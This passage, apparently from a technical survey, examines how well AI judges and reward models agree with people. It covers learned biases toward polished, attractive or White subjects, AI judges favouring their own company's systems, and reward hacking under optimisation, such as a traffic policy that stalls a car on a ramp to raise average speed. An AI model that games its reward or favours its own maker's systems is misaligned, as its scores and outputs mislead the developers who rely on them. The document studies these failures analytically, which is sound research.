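Harder image pairs may explain the older reward models' low scores on MMRB2 better than drift does. On Parthasarathy's images, which came from open models, PickScore and GPT-4o had correlations equivalent to 67% and 65% accuracy. On MMRB2's newer images, they scored 59% and 60%. If PickScore's outdated training images were the main problem, its score should have fallen much more than that of GPT-4o, which didn't learn to judge from those images. The similar falls suggest that MMRB2's pairs are harder, although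 GPT-4o's score may be low partly because it helped filter the pairs. A proper test of drift would have the same people and the same scorer judge older and newer images for the same prompts.

### Misread labels and copied ones

Some scorers differ from what people want in a consistent direction. The scorer may have fit its labels poorly, which a better model could fix, or it may have learned a bias in the labels, which a better model would only reproduce more accurately.

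#### Unpolished images

HPSv3 gives lower scores to deliberately unpolished images even when the prompt asks for them. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary image descriptions so that they requested qualities labelers usually dislike, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Image models then generated images from both versions of each description, and each scorer had to pick the image that better fit the rewritten prompt. The correct answers came from a large vision-language judge, whose ratings agreed closely with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.80).

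| Scorer | Trained on human preferences for images | Picked the fitting image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% |
| CLIP | No | 91% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% |

CLIP is poor at predicting which image people prefer (51% on MMRB2), but here it easily beat the reward models built from it, so the prompts were not too hard to understand. Preference training had taught the reward models to score polished images above images that matched the prompt better.

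The bias also appears with images of emotions and with real photographs. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 chose the angry face over an otherwise similar happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. For each of 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain, Guo and colleagues generated a clean image of the same subject. HPSv3 scored the clean images an average of 5.9 points higher than the photographs, on a scale from about 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the effect.

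Guo and colleagues object to developers using average taste as a reward even when a user has asked for something else. They accept that HPSv3 predicts average taste because its developers trained it to, and say this is not a technical failure.

The way HPSv3's labelers and training pairs were selected makes it likely that the model copied the labelers' preferences. Labelers had to match professional artists' choices 80% of the time to take part, and HPSv3 was trained only on pairs where confidence in the labelers' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes many careless labels, but also most of the pairs on which tastes differ. If few training prompts asked for an ugly image, though, the labels contain little evidence of what people would have chosen for such a prompt, and HPSv3 may instead have extended a general preference for polish to a case its labels didn't cover.

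#### Attractive faces

The evidence for copying is stronger for attractive faces, because Mannering and colleagues tested people as well as scorers. They asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only image fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

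The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, and recorded how each reward model's score changed. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five preference-trained models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30 and disappeared with more detailed captions. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for CLIP, which had no preference training.

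The instructions for ImageReward's labelers also mentioned personal taste the least. All of this is consistent with the scorers having learned the bias from people. But ImageReward differs from the other models in other ways too, so the instructions may not be the only reason its bias is smaller.

Optimizing an image for a biased score can override the prompt. When asked for "a photo of an unattractive face", the image model PixArt-α produced faces that a classifier rated, on average, 0.15 out of 1 for attractiveness. Adjusting the random starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score increased that average to 0.87.

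This bias is easier to correct than most because it concerns a single attribute that another model can estimate. Adjusting HPSv3's scores for predicted attractiveness reduced the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from one generator. This kind of correction only works for biases the developer already knows about.

#### Race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested scorers on sets of images designed to differ mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, whether the prompt described the person in positive or negative terms. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. For prompts about occupations, scorers tended to favor whichever gender holds most of the jobs in that occupation.

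They also started with images of people from different groups and optimized them for prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". With HPSv2 as the scorer, the researchers' classifier labeled the final person White in 89% of the images that initially showed a non-White person. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. The classifier uses CLIP, so optimizing on a scorer built from CLIP might have misled it in some cases. That is less likely to explain ImageReward's result, because ImageReward is built from BLIP.

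It is less clear here whether the scorers learned their bias from the human labels. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found racial and gender preferences in the data used to train HPS and PickScore. But CLIP, which had no preference training, generally ranked Black people last, so some of the bias must come from CLIP's original training on images and captions. Preference training seems to have changed the pattern, since HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on preferences, ranks Asian people lowest.

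The source of the bias matters for fixing it, but the score is wrong either way, because a prompt for a photo of a doctor gives no reason to prefer one race to another. If labelers shared the scorer's preference, the scorer would agree with them and still be a bad measure of image quality.

### Yes/no checklists

Vision-language judges do much better when they answer a list of specific questions. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images that combine elements from several reference pictures. Gemini 3 Pro wrote yes/no questions for each task, some about the whole image and others about details such as whether a particular object had kept its texture. Five people and several AI judges then answered 5,924 of these questions about 800 images.

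The closest task in MMRB2 is editing that combines several images, and two of the same judges took part in both studies:

| Judge | MMRB2: prefers the same edit as people | MDMR-Bench: gives the same yes/no answer | Cohen's kappa | Kappa on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 85% | 0.64 | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 80% | 0.47 | 74% |

The last column shows what agreement would be if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa and agreement imply that one answer, presumably "yes", made up about 71% of the total, so a program that always gave that answer would be right that often. Gemini's 85% agreement is therefore less impressive than it looks, but the judge still clearly beat that program and its own score on MMRB2. GPT-5.4 did about as well, with 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.62.

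Zheng and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.86 between Gemini 3 Pro and people. This figure probably comes from scores that combine several answers, where some of the errors cancel out. It can't describe the individual answers, because with only two possible answers Spearman's rho equals Pearson's r, which was 0.64.

Specific questions only partly explain the higher agreement. MMRB2 left out pairs that were easy for AI judges, while MDMR-Bench did not. The four image models in the human study also varied widely in quality, with overall benchmark scores from 50% to 85%, so many failures were probably obvious. A judge comparing two good images from one model would have a harder task.

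On the checklist, judges still agreed with the annotators less often than the annotators agreed with each other. The five annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, which implies that two of them gave the same answer about 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro matched their majority 85% of the time, although a majority is usually easier to match than one person's answer.

The people and the judges also answered the same questions, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote, so the human study doesn't test whether the questions cover what people care about when they choose between two images. Zheng and colleagues checked a sample of the questions by hand, but they also chose the weights that turn the answers into an overall score. Visual quality counts for only 10% of that score, so someone who cares mostly about how good the picture looks might rank the images differently.

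## Errors that averaging removes and errors that judges share

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank AI systems correctly, provided its mistakes are random. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, and a judge matches the human choice 60% of the time, whichever system won. The judge then picks A in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of comparisons. A's lead shrinks from 20 points to 4, but the judge still ranks A first, even though its kappa is only 0.19.

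Now suppose the judge also leans slightly toward B, perhaps because B formats its answers more neatly, and that this moves 3 verdicts in every 100 from A to B. A now wins only 49% of comparisons, and extra verdicts make the wrong ranking more certain:

| Number of verdicts | Chance that the unbiased judge ranks A first | Chance that the biased judge ranks A first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 42% |
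| 1,000 | 90% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The bias lowers the judge's agreement with people from 60% to about 59%, so it would be hard to detect from agreement on single comparisons. A bias also doesn't change a ranking if it affects every system equally. For example, a judge that favors long answers will still rank systems correctly if their answers are all the same length.

Some researchers defend AI judges by arguing that they evaluate whole systems accurately even though their judgments of individual items are noisy. Whether that is true depends on how much of a judge's error is random.

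### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this defense with hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance. They took 4,000 comparisons of nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user sends a request to two anonymous systems and votes for the better answer. Each comparison had one user's vote. Five AI judges evaluated every comparison with the answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

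The first hypothesis was that the judges would agree poorly with single votes (a median kappa below 0.6) but rank the systems well (a median Kendall's tau above 0.8). The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Definite verdicts that match the vote | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
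| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are too low because the study left out users' ties, so every tie a judge gave counted as a disagreement. The third column corrects for this, and is calculated from each judge's kappa and share of ties, assuming the votes split evenly between the left and right answers.

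The results for Flash-Lite and Haiku fit the defense well, because both judges disagreed with about three votes in ten and still put nearly all the systems in the right order. Luna's ranking was little better than a random one, which would get 18 pairs wrong on average. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so the problem may be that setting rather than the model. Without Luna, the median tau rises to 0.78, which is still below the threshold.

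The two larger Claude models did worse than the small one. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. The explanation would fit the plateau in newer judges' scores on MT-Bench.

With only nine systems, the rankings can't show whether a judge's errors were random. When Han and Kim simulated judges that made as many mistakes as the real ones, but at random, every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. Comparing how judges and voters scored each company's systems gives better evidence. Opus scored Anthropic's systems 10 percentage points higher than voters did and Alibaba's 19 points lower, while Luna scored Anthropic's 25 points higher. In the example above, 3 points were enough to reverse a ranking. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and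 Sonnet judges placed it fourth.

Judges favoring their own company's systems explains only part of this. Flash-Lite favored Google's systems and the two larger Claude models favored Anthropic's, but Haiku marked Anthropic's systems down by 10 points, and Luna, an OpenAI model, showed no clear preference for OpenAI's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also warn that earlier measurements of self-preference may be badly inflated, since a judge that gets a question wrong can prefer its own answer simply because it fails to detect the error. Averaging won't remove a 25-point difference between judge and voters, whatever the cause.

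Another hypothesis was that identifying the system voters preferred overall would typically take no more than twice as many judge verdicts as human votes. The study tested this on 23 pairs of systems between which voters had a clear preference. It drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons for each pair and checked how often a sample pointed to the preferred system. The hypothesis held for every judge except Luna.

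The result for the typical pair doesn't show how much the judges differed, though. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the preferred system with 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on 8 of them. A judge applies the same preferences every time, whereas each vote comes from a different user, so a well-aligned judge can be less noisy than the voters. Sonnet never became reliable on 6 of the pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge's preference was either reversed or too weak to detect with 100 verdicts.

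### Averaging ratings

Ratings also agree better after averaging. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three AI judges rate chatbot answers for traits such as caution, boldness and verbosity. On 300 individual answers, the correlation between people's ratings and the judges' ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for caution. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models that wrote the answers, the range rose to 0.38–0.78.

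The 300 answers were a deliberate mix of low, middle and high judge scores, which widens the spread of scores and so raises the correlations. With the judges' averages taken over all 2,500 answers in the study, the model-level correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. Averaging therefore helped, but deference had the lowest correlation both times. The judges also agreed least with one another on deference, so they may have understood it differently.

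Noise in the human verbosity ratings could explain most of what looks like a judge bias that survived averaging. The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, while people's had a correlation of only 0.44. Contreras takes this as evidence that judges nearly equate verbosity with length. But the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this with the attenuation formula (0.44/√0.31) raises their correlation with length to about 0.79. With 25 models, this estimate is rough.

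### What a second judge adds

A developer with no human labels can check one judge's conclusions against another's. Han and Kim predicted that a conclusion would be more trustworthy if judges from two companies both reached it. They tested this with the three cheaper judges on 23 pairs of systems where human voters favored one system by a statistically significant margin.

| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion, out of 23 | Conclusions that match the votes |
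|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Luna agrees with Haiku | 8 | 7 |
| Luna agrees with Flash-Lite | 8 | 7 |

The results supported the prediction. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the votes, compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared. But the whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes, and doing so left the developer without a conclusion on 15 of the 23 pairs. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite removed no mistakes because each made only one, and it was the same one. A developer who saw two judges agree on so few pairs would know that something was wrong, but not which judge was making the mistakes.

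The results supported the last hypothesis, that judges would disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons more often than chance predicts. When all three cheaper judges gave a definite verdict, all three opposed the vote in 15.8% of comparisons. The figure would have been 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent.

This sounds like evidence of shared bias, but unreliable votes could produce it too. Suppose a voter picks the better answer 75% of the time, each judge picks it 85% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. Each judge then opposes the vote in 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 32.5% of comparisons. Cubing that figure gives an expected rate of 3.4% for all three together. The real rate would be

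0.75 × 0.15³ + 0.25 × 0.85³ = 15.6%

because a voter's mistake usually puts all three judges on the other side at once. These figures almost reproduce the observed ones without any shared judge error. The real judges were not equally accurate, so the close match is partly luck, but Han and Kim also think voter noise contributed substantially. The cheaper judges all reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of systems, where the noise in single votes largely averages out. Arena's own finding that voters agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time has the same ambiguity.

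Collecting many labels for each item removes this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used items labeled by 100 people each and treated the most common label as correct. Nine AI judges from seven model families labeled the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that Elangovan and colleagues used. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

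Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The number of independent votes a panel of judges provides depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges provide nine independent votes if φ is 0 and only one if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets.

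The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Panels are still useful because a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and a panel protects against choosing the worst. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% overall. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

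Some of this overlap may come from defensible answers that are counted as errors. A third of Kohli's items were those that divided people most. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine judges that choose the second label are all counted as wrong. Kohli adjusted for how divided people were, and this explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. But that adjustment treats the judges' choices on a divided item as independent guesses, when the judges may share one defensible reading.

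Panels of AI reviewers have a similar limit. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that a panel of eight models rating machine-learning papers agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. It also reports that after reading one another's reviews, the models agreed more with one another but no more with people.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

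Mukherjee and colleagues looked for cases where judges agree with each other but not with people. Their study covers 42 judges and two sets of answers in Indian languages. In one set, five of the judges and three people rated each answer. The table gives the average correlation between two individual raters of each kind.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Last column as a share of person–person agreement |
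|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. A developer who measured only agreement among the judges would miss this gap and conclude that they were as reliable as people. Noise in the human labels can't explain the gap, because it affects both labels when two people are compared but only one when a person is compared with a judge. The gap nearly closed on task quality, which has requirements that a rater can check.

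The paper classes hallucinations as a subjective criterion, which seems odd for a question about invented facts, although people agreed on it only weakly. Perhaps they couldn't easily check the claims. If so, the judges might sometimes have been right and the people wrong, and the correlations alone can't rule this out.

Mukherjee and colleagues express the gap as an angle. Take one rater's scores, subtract their average, and treat the results as the coordinates of an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between two raters' arrows is exactly their correlation, so

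angle = arccos(r)

A correlation of 1 corresponds to an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0.5 to 60°, and no correlation to 90°. The angle contains the same information as the correlation, but it makes clear that a judge can spread its scores more widely without agreeing any better with people. For example, doubling all of a judge's scores makes its arrow longer without changing its direction.

The next table compares each rater with the average of the same two people, so that judges and the remaining person have an equally easy target.

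| Criterion | One judge | Average of five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° |

Five judges together beat one person on task quality but not on the other two criteria. The effective-votes formula explains why the gains run out. If a judge's scores have a correlation of r with people and ρ with another judge's scores, then the average of k such judges has a correlation with people of about

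r · √(k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ])

which can't exceed r/√ρ. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each judge and keeps what they share, including any preference that people don't have.

For linguistic acceptability, the limit is 0.25/√0.36 = 0.42, or 65°, just short of one person. For hallucinations, it is 0.29/√0.35 = 0.49, or about 60°, slightly better than one person. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of any size would match one person on either criterion, but they assume that the gains keep shrinking at a constant rate as judges are added. Under the formula, the gains shrink more slowly, so a large panel might overtake one person on hallucinations. Matching one person would still be a low standard for an unlimited panel, since an unlimited panel of people would reach a correlation of about 0.73 on both criteria.

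Further training didn't close the gap either. On the second set of answers, which gave health advice, the researchers trained three open models on human labels. The spread of the models' scores grew from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but their average correlation with the human labels rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. An angle calculated over all four criteria stayed between 87° and 88°, and at most 3.5% of the change in any model's scores was in the direction of the human scores. Showing one trained model examples of human ratings in its prompt worked better, with a correlation of 0.18.

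These results may understate what training can do. The health labels came from a merged pool of 15 annotators, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed with one another, and the highest correlation a judge could reach may be low. On other tasks, training has brought judges into closer agreement with people. For example, Lyu and colleagues' correction to a small judge did this.

### Judges that see the same things and weigh them differently

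Judges can agree about the qualities of two answers and still choose different winners. *JudgeProfile* found this among seven human raters and, on a much larger scale, among 21 AI judges. The AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures include only verdicts that a judge repeated when the answers swapped places, which leaves out many of the hardest comparisons.

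In one example, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and every judge with a consistent view found the first more insightful. Overall, eight judges preferred one plan and 11 preferred the other.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute by fitting a statistical model that predicts the judge's overall choices from its attribute verdicts. A judge's weights hardly changed when the researchers used a different half of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. Between judges, the weights had an average correlation of 0.61. So each judge has its own stable way of weighting the attributes, which a diverse panel can partly average out, but the judges' weights also have a good deal in common.

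AI judges share some judgments that differ from people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models took the role of the poster and decided whether each reply had persuaded them. They agreed less with the real posters (kappas of 0.08 to 0.18) than with one another (0.19 to 0.55).

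Each label comes from one person, so noise must account for some of that difference. But Chen and colleagues found that replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Random noise in the labels would weaken this pattern but not reverse it. The reversal is therefore better evidence of a shared bias than a count of how often several judges disagree with the same human label. Combining these models into a panel would not remove that bias.

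Human labels can correct the weights judges give to different attributes, which adding more judges can't do. *JudgeProfile* kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights from each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset with very obvious style differences reduced the gain to 4.0 points. In a test on four judges, 256 labels per dataset were enough for gains of 1.7 to 4.1 points. Some of the reference labels came from AI preferences or benchmark answers, so the gain in agreement with people may differ.

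When two judges in *JudgeProfile* chose different winners, they agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66% of the time, and about as often on which was more factually accurate. When they disagree on these attributes, at least one judge is usually wrong. Changing how much accuracy counts won't fix the verdict of a judge that has misread the answers.

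## What a correlation does and does not guarantee when the score is optimised

Developers who find that a scorer agrees with people often go on to optimize its scores, expecting quality to rise with them. That expectation rests on an argument with two premises:

1. Among the reference policy's outputs, higher scores tend to go with higher human judgments.
2. Optimization raises the score.

The developer's conclusion that people will judge the optimized outputs to be better doesn't follow from the premises alone. A correlation describes the reference policy's outputs as a whole, while optimization favors the few with the highest scores. Even a weak correlation is enough for quality to rise if score and quality have the same relationship among those few outputs as they do overall, but otherwise a nearly perfect correlation may not be enough.

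### When weak agreement is enough

Suppose that, across one model's answers to a prompt, quality and score are jointly normal with correlation r. Measure each in standard deviations from its own average. An answer with a score of z then has an expected quality of r · z. For best-of-N sampling, if m_N is the expected highest score among N answers,

expected gain in quality = r · m_N

For N = 16, m_N is 1.77. A scorer with a correlation of 0.3 therefore improves quality by 0.53 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.8 improves it by 1.41. The gain is positive for any r above 0 and grows with N.

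The main effect of weak agreement is that a scorer must choose from more answers to get the same result. Choosing from just 3 answers with the better scorer gives a better result than choosing from 16 with the weaker one. The weaker scorer would need nearly half a million answers to match what the better one achieves with 16.

Weak agreement also makes the gain in quality look larger than it is. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) assume that the score equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. They derive that the share of a rise in score that comes from higher quality equals quality's share of the variance in the scores, which is r², the square of the correlation between score and quality. This share is 64% at a correlation of 0.8 but only 9% at 0.3, where a developer who reported the rise in score as a rise in quality would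 overstate the improvement about elevenfold.

The r in this formula may differ from the correlation in a published evaluation. It may be lower because best-of-N compares one model's answers to one prompt, where agreement is often lower than it is between different models, as it was for the image judges on MMRB2. It may be higher because r is the correlation with quality, and noise in one person's labels can lower the measured correlation. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36 and the scorer doesn't share their mistakes, the attenuation formula raises a measured correlation of 0.3 to 0.5, which raises the expected gain from choosing among 16 answers from 0.53 to 0.88.

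### When strong agreement is not enough

Now suppose that a scorer gives exactly the right score to 999 of every 1,000 outputs from a model, half of them worth 0 and half worth 1. The other output is worth −1 but gets a score of 2, perhaps because it supports a dangerous claim with an impressive, invented source.

This scorer has a correlation of 0.98 with true value, and it correctly orders 99.6% of the pairs whose values differ. But the output it scores highest has a true value of −1, while an average output has a true value of about 0.5.

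The damage depends on how many outputs the optimizer searches. The table compares the expected gain over a random output, in standard deviations of quality, for this flawed scorer and two jointly normal ones.

| N | Normal, r = 0.3 | Normal, r = 0.8 | Flawed, r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 2.59 | −1.52 |
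| 10,000 | 1.16 | 3.08 | −2.98 |

The flawed scorer's gain can't exceed 1, because its good outputs are only one standard deviation above average. It does best at N = 8, when the bad output rarely appears. By N = 100 even the scorer with a correlation of 0.3 does better, and from N = 289 onward the flawed scorer's choice is worse on average than a random output.

A validation set could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none of the bad ones, in which case the measured correlation would be 1.

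The general problem is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The usual wording dates from the 1990s: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways this can happen. The optimizer may select for noise, as in the normal examples, or reach extreme scores where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds, as with the flawed scorer. It may also select for a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, such as length, or deliberately manipulate the scorer.

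### The rise and fall in experiments

In experiments from 2022, reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, and in some cases the true reward rose before it fell. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The true reward fell for five of the proxies, and for four of those the drop came abruptly once the policy passed a certain size.

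In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all the cars and the true aim was short commutes. Small policies let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that it wouldn't slow the traffic. This raised the average speed but left the car stuck.

Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation. The correlation was still somewhat useful as a warning, because the most highly correlated proxies produced no hacking and the negatively correlated proxy produced the most.

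Gao and colleagues measured the same effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of people. It labeled the comparisons that trained smaller proxy models, and the team then optimized the proxies and tracked the gold score. They measured optimization by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's outputs and is what the usual RLHF penalty charges for. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

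best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. In the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if the peak came at N = 16, the whole gain would be gone by about N = 4,200. The team chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

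If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would have risen whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to proxies becoming unreliable on outputs unlike their training data. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less when they were optimised. The gold score also comes from a model, so the curves show where two reward models diverge. Human judgements might diverge from the proxy earlier or later.

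Later work found the same curve in *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fit well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, a variable for which the 2022 work had found no clean formula. They prove that if true rewards are independent and normal,

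gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K and the information in the labels each set a limit, and the lower one applies. Raising K above log(pM) therefore brings little benefit and risks over-optimization.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity increases by only 40% over the 500-fold range tested. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when noise made a third of the labels differ from the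 gold model's preference.

These results suggest that the normal model describes optimization well up to the peak. But Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find the peak, which a developer without a gold score can't do.

Theorists disagree about how much of the later fall best-of-N itself causes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it can be optimal with the right N, under strict conditions, but suffers from reward hacking when N is large. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to judging reward models by squared error in this setting. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the squared error but not which output wins. The paper proves that best-of-N is optimal under a more suitable error measure, but it also offers a modified version whose performance doesn't decay as N grows.

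### Errors with heavy tails

A policy can also raise its score enormously while the quality of its outputs barely changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can happen when a scorer's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A few extreme values can then dominate the average.

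Suppose the chance that a reference policy's output scores above t is 1/t³ for every t of at least 1. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. If a new policy produces such outputs once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 1.5, or 1.7 standard deviations, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.013. If the scores were normally distributed, a rise of 1.7 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5.

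If those extreme scores are errors, people see almost no improvement, because 99.9% of the outputs are as good as before. A policy that goes further into the tail can get the same rise in score with an even smaller KL divergence, so a KL penalty can't rule out such policies. The theorem proves that these policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training would find them.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the expected quality of the best policy rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper limit.

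Independence is essential to that result. One of the paper's examples has normally distributed quality and a scorer that is exact except on outputs within one standard deviation of average, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is right on average at every level of quality, and its correlation with quality works out at 0.52. But nearly all the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors. The paper gives the expected quality of these outputs as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because the best of the middling outputs need smaller errors to reach a given score. The argument still holds, since expected quality doesn't rise beyond the middling range however strict the selection.

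Existing reward models seem to have light tails. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

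If an AI judge scores from 1 to 10, its scores are bounded and can't have heavy tails. But a bounded scale doesn't prevent reward hacking. For example, the flawed scorer with a correlation of 0.98 can be hacked even though it never gives a score above 2.

If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why the gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related, so optimising a policy for high scores also gives it features that people dislike. Other theoretical work also treats tails and this relationship as separate causes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error can determine whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and true value are independent,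 and gives an example in which the largest errors accompany the lowest true values, so maximising the measure lowers the true value.

### A guarantee that depends on the correlation

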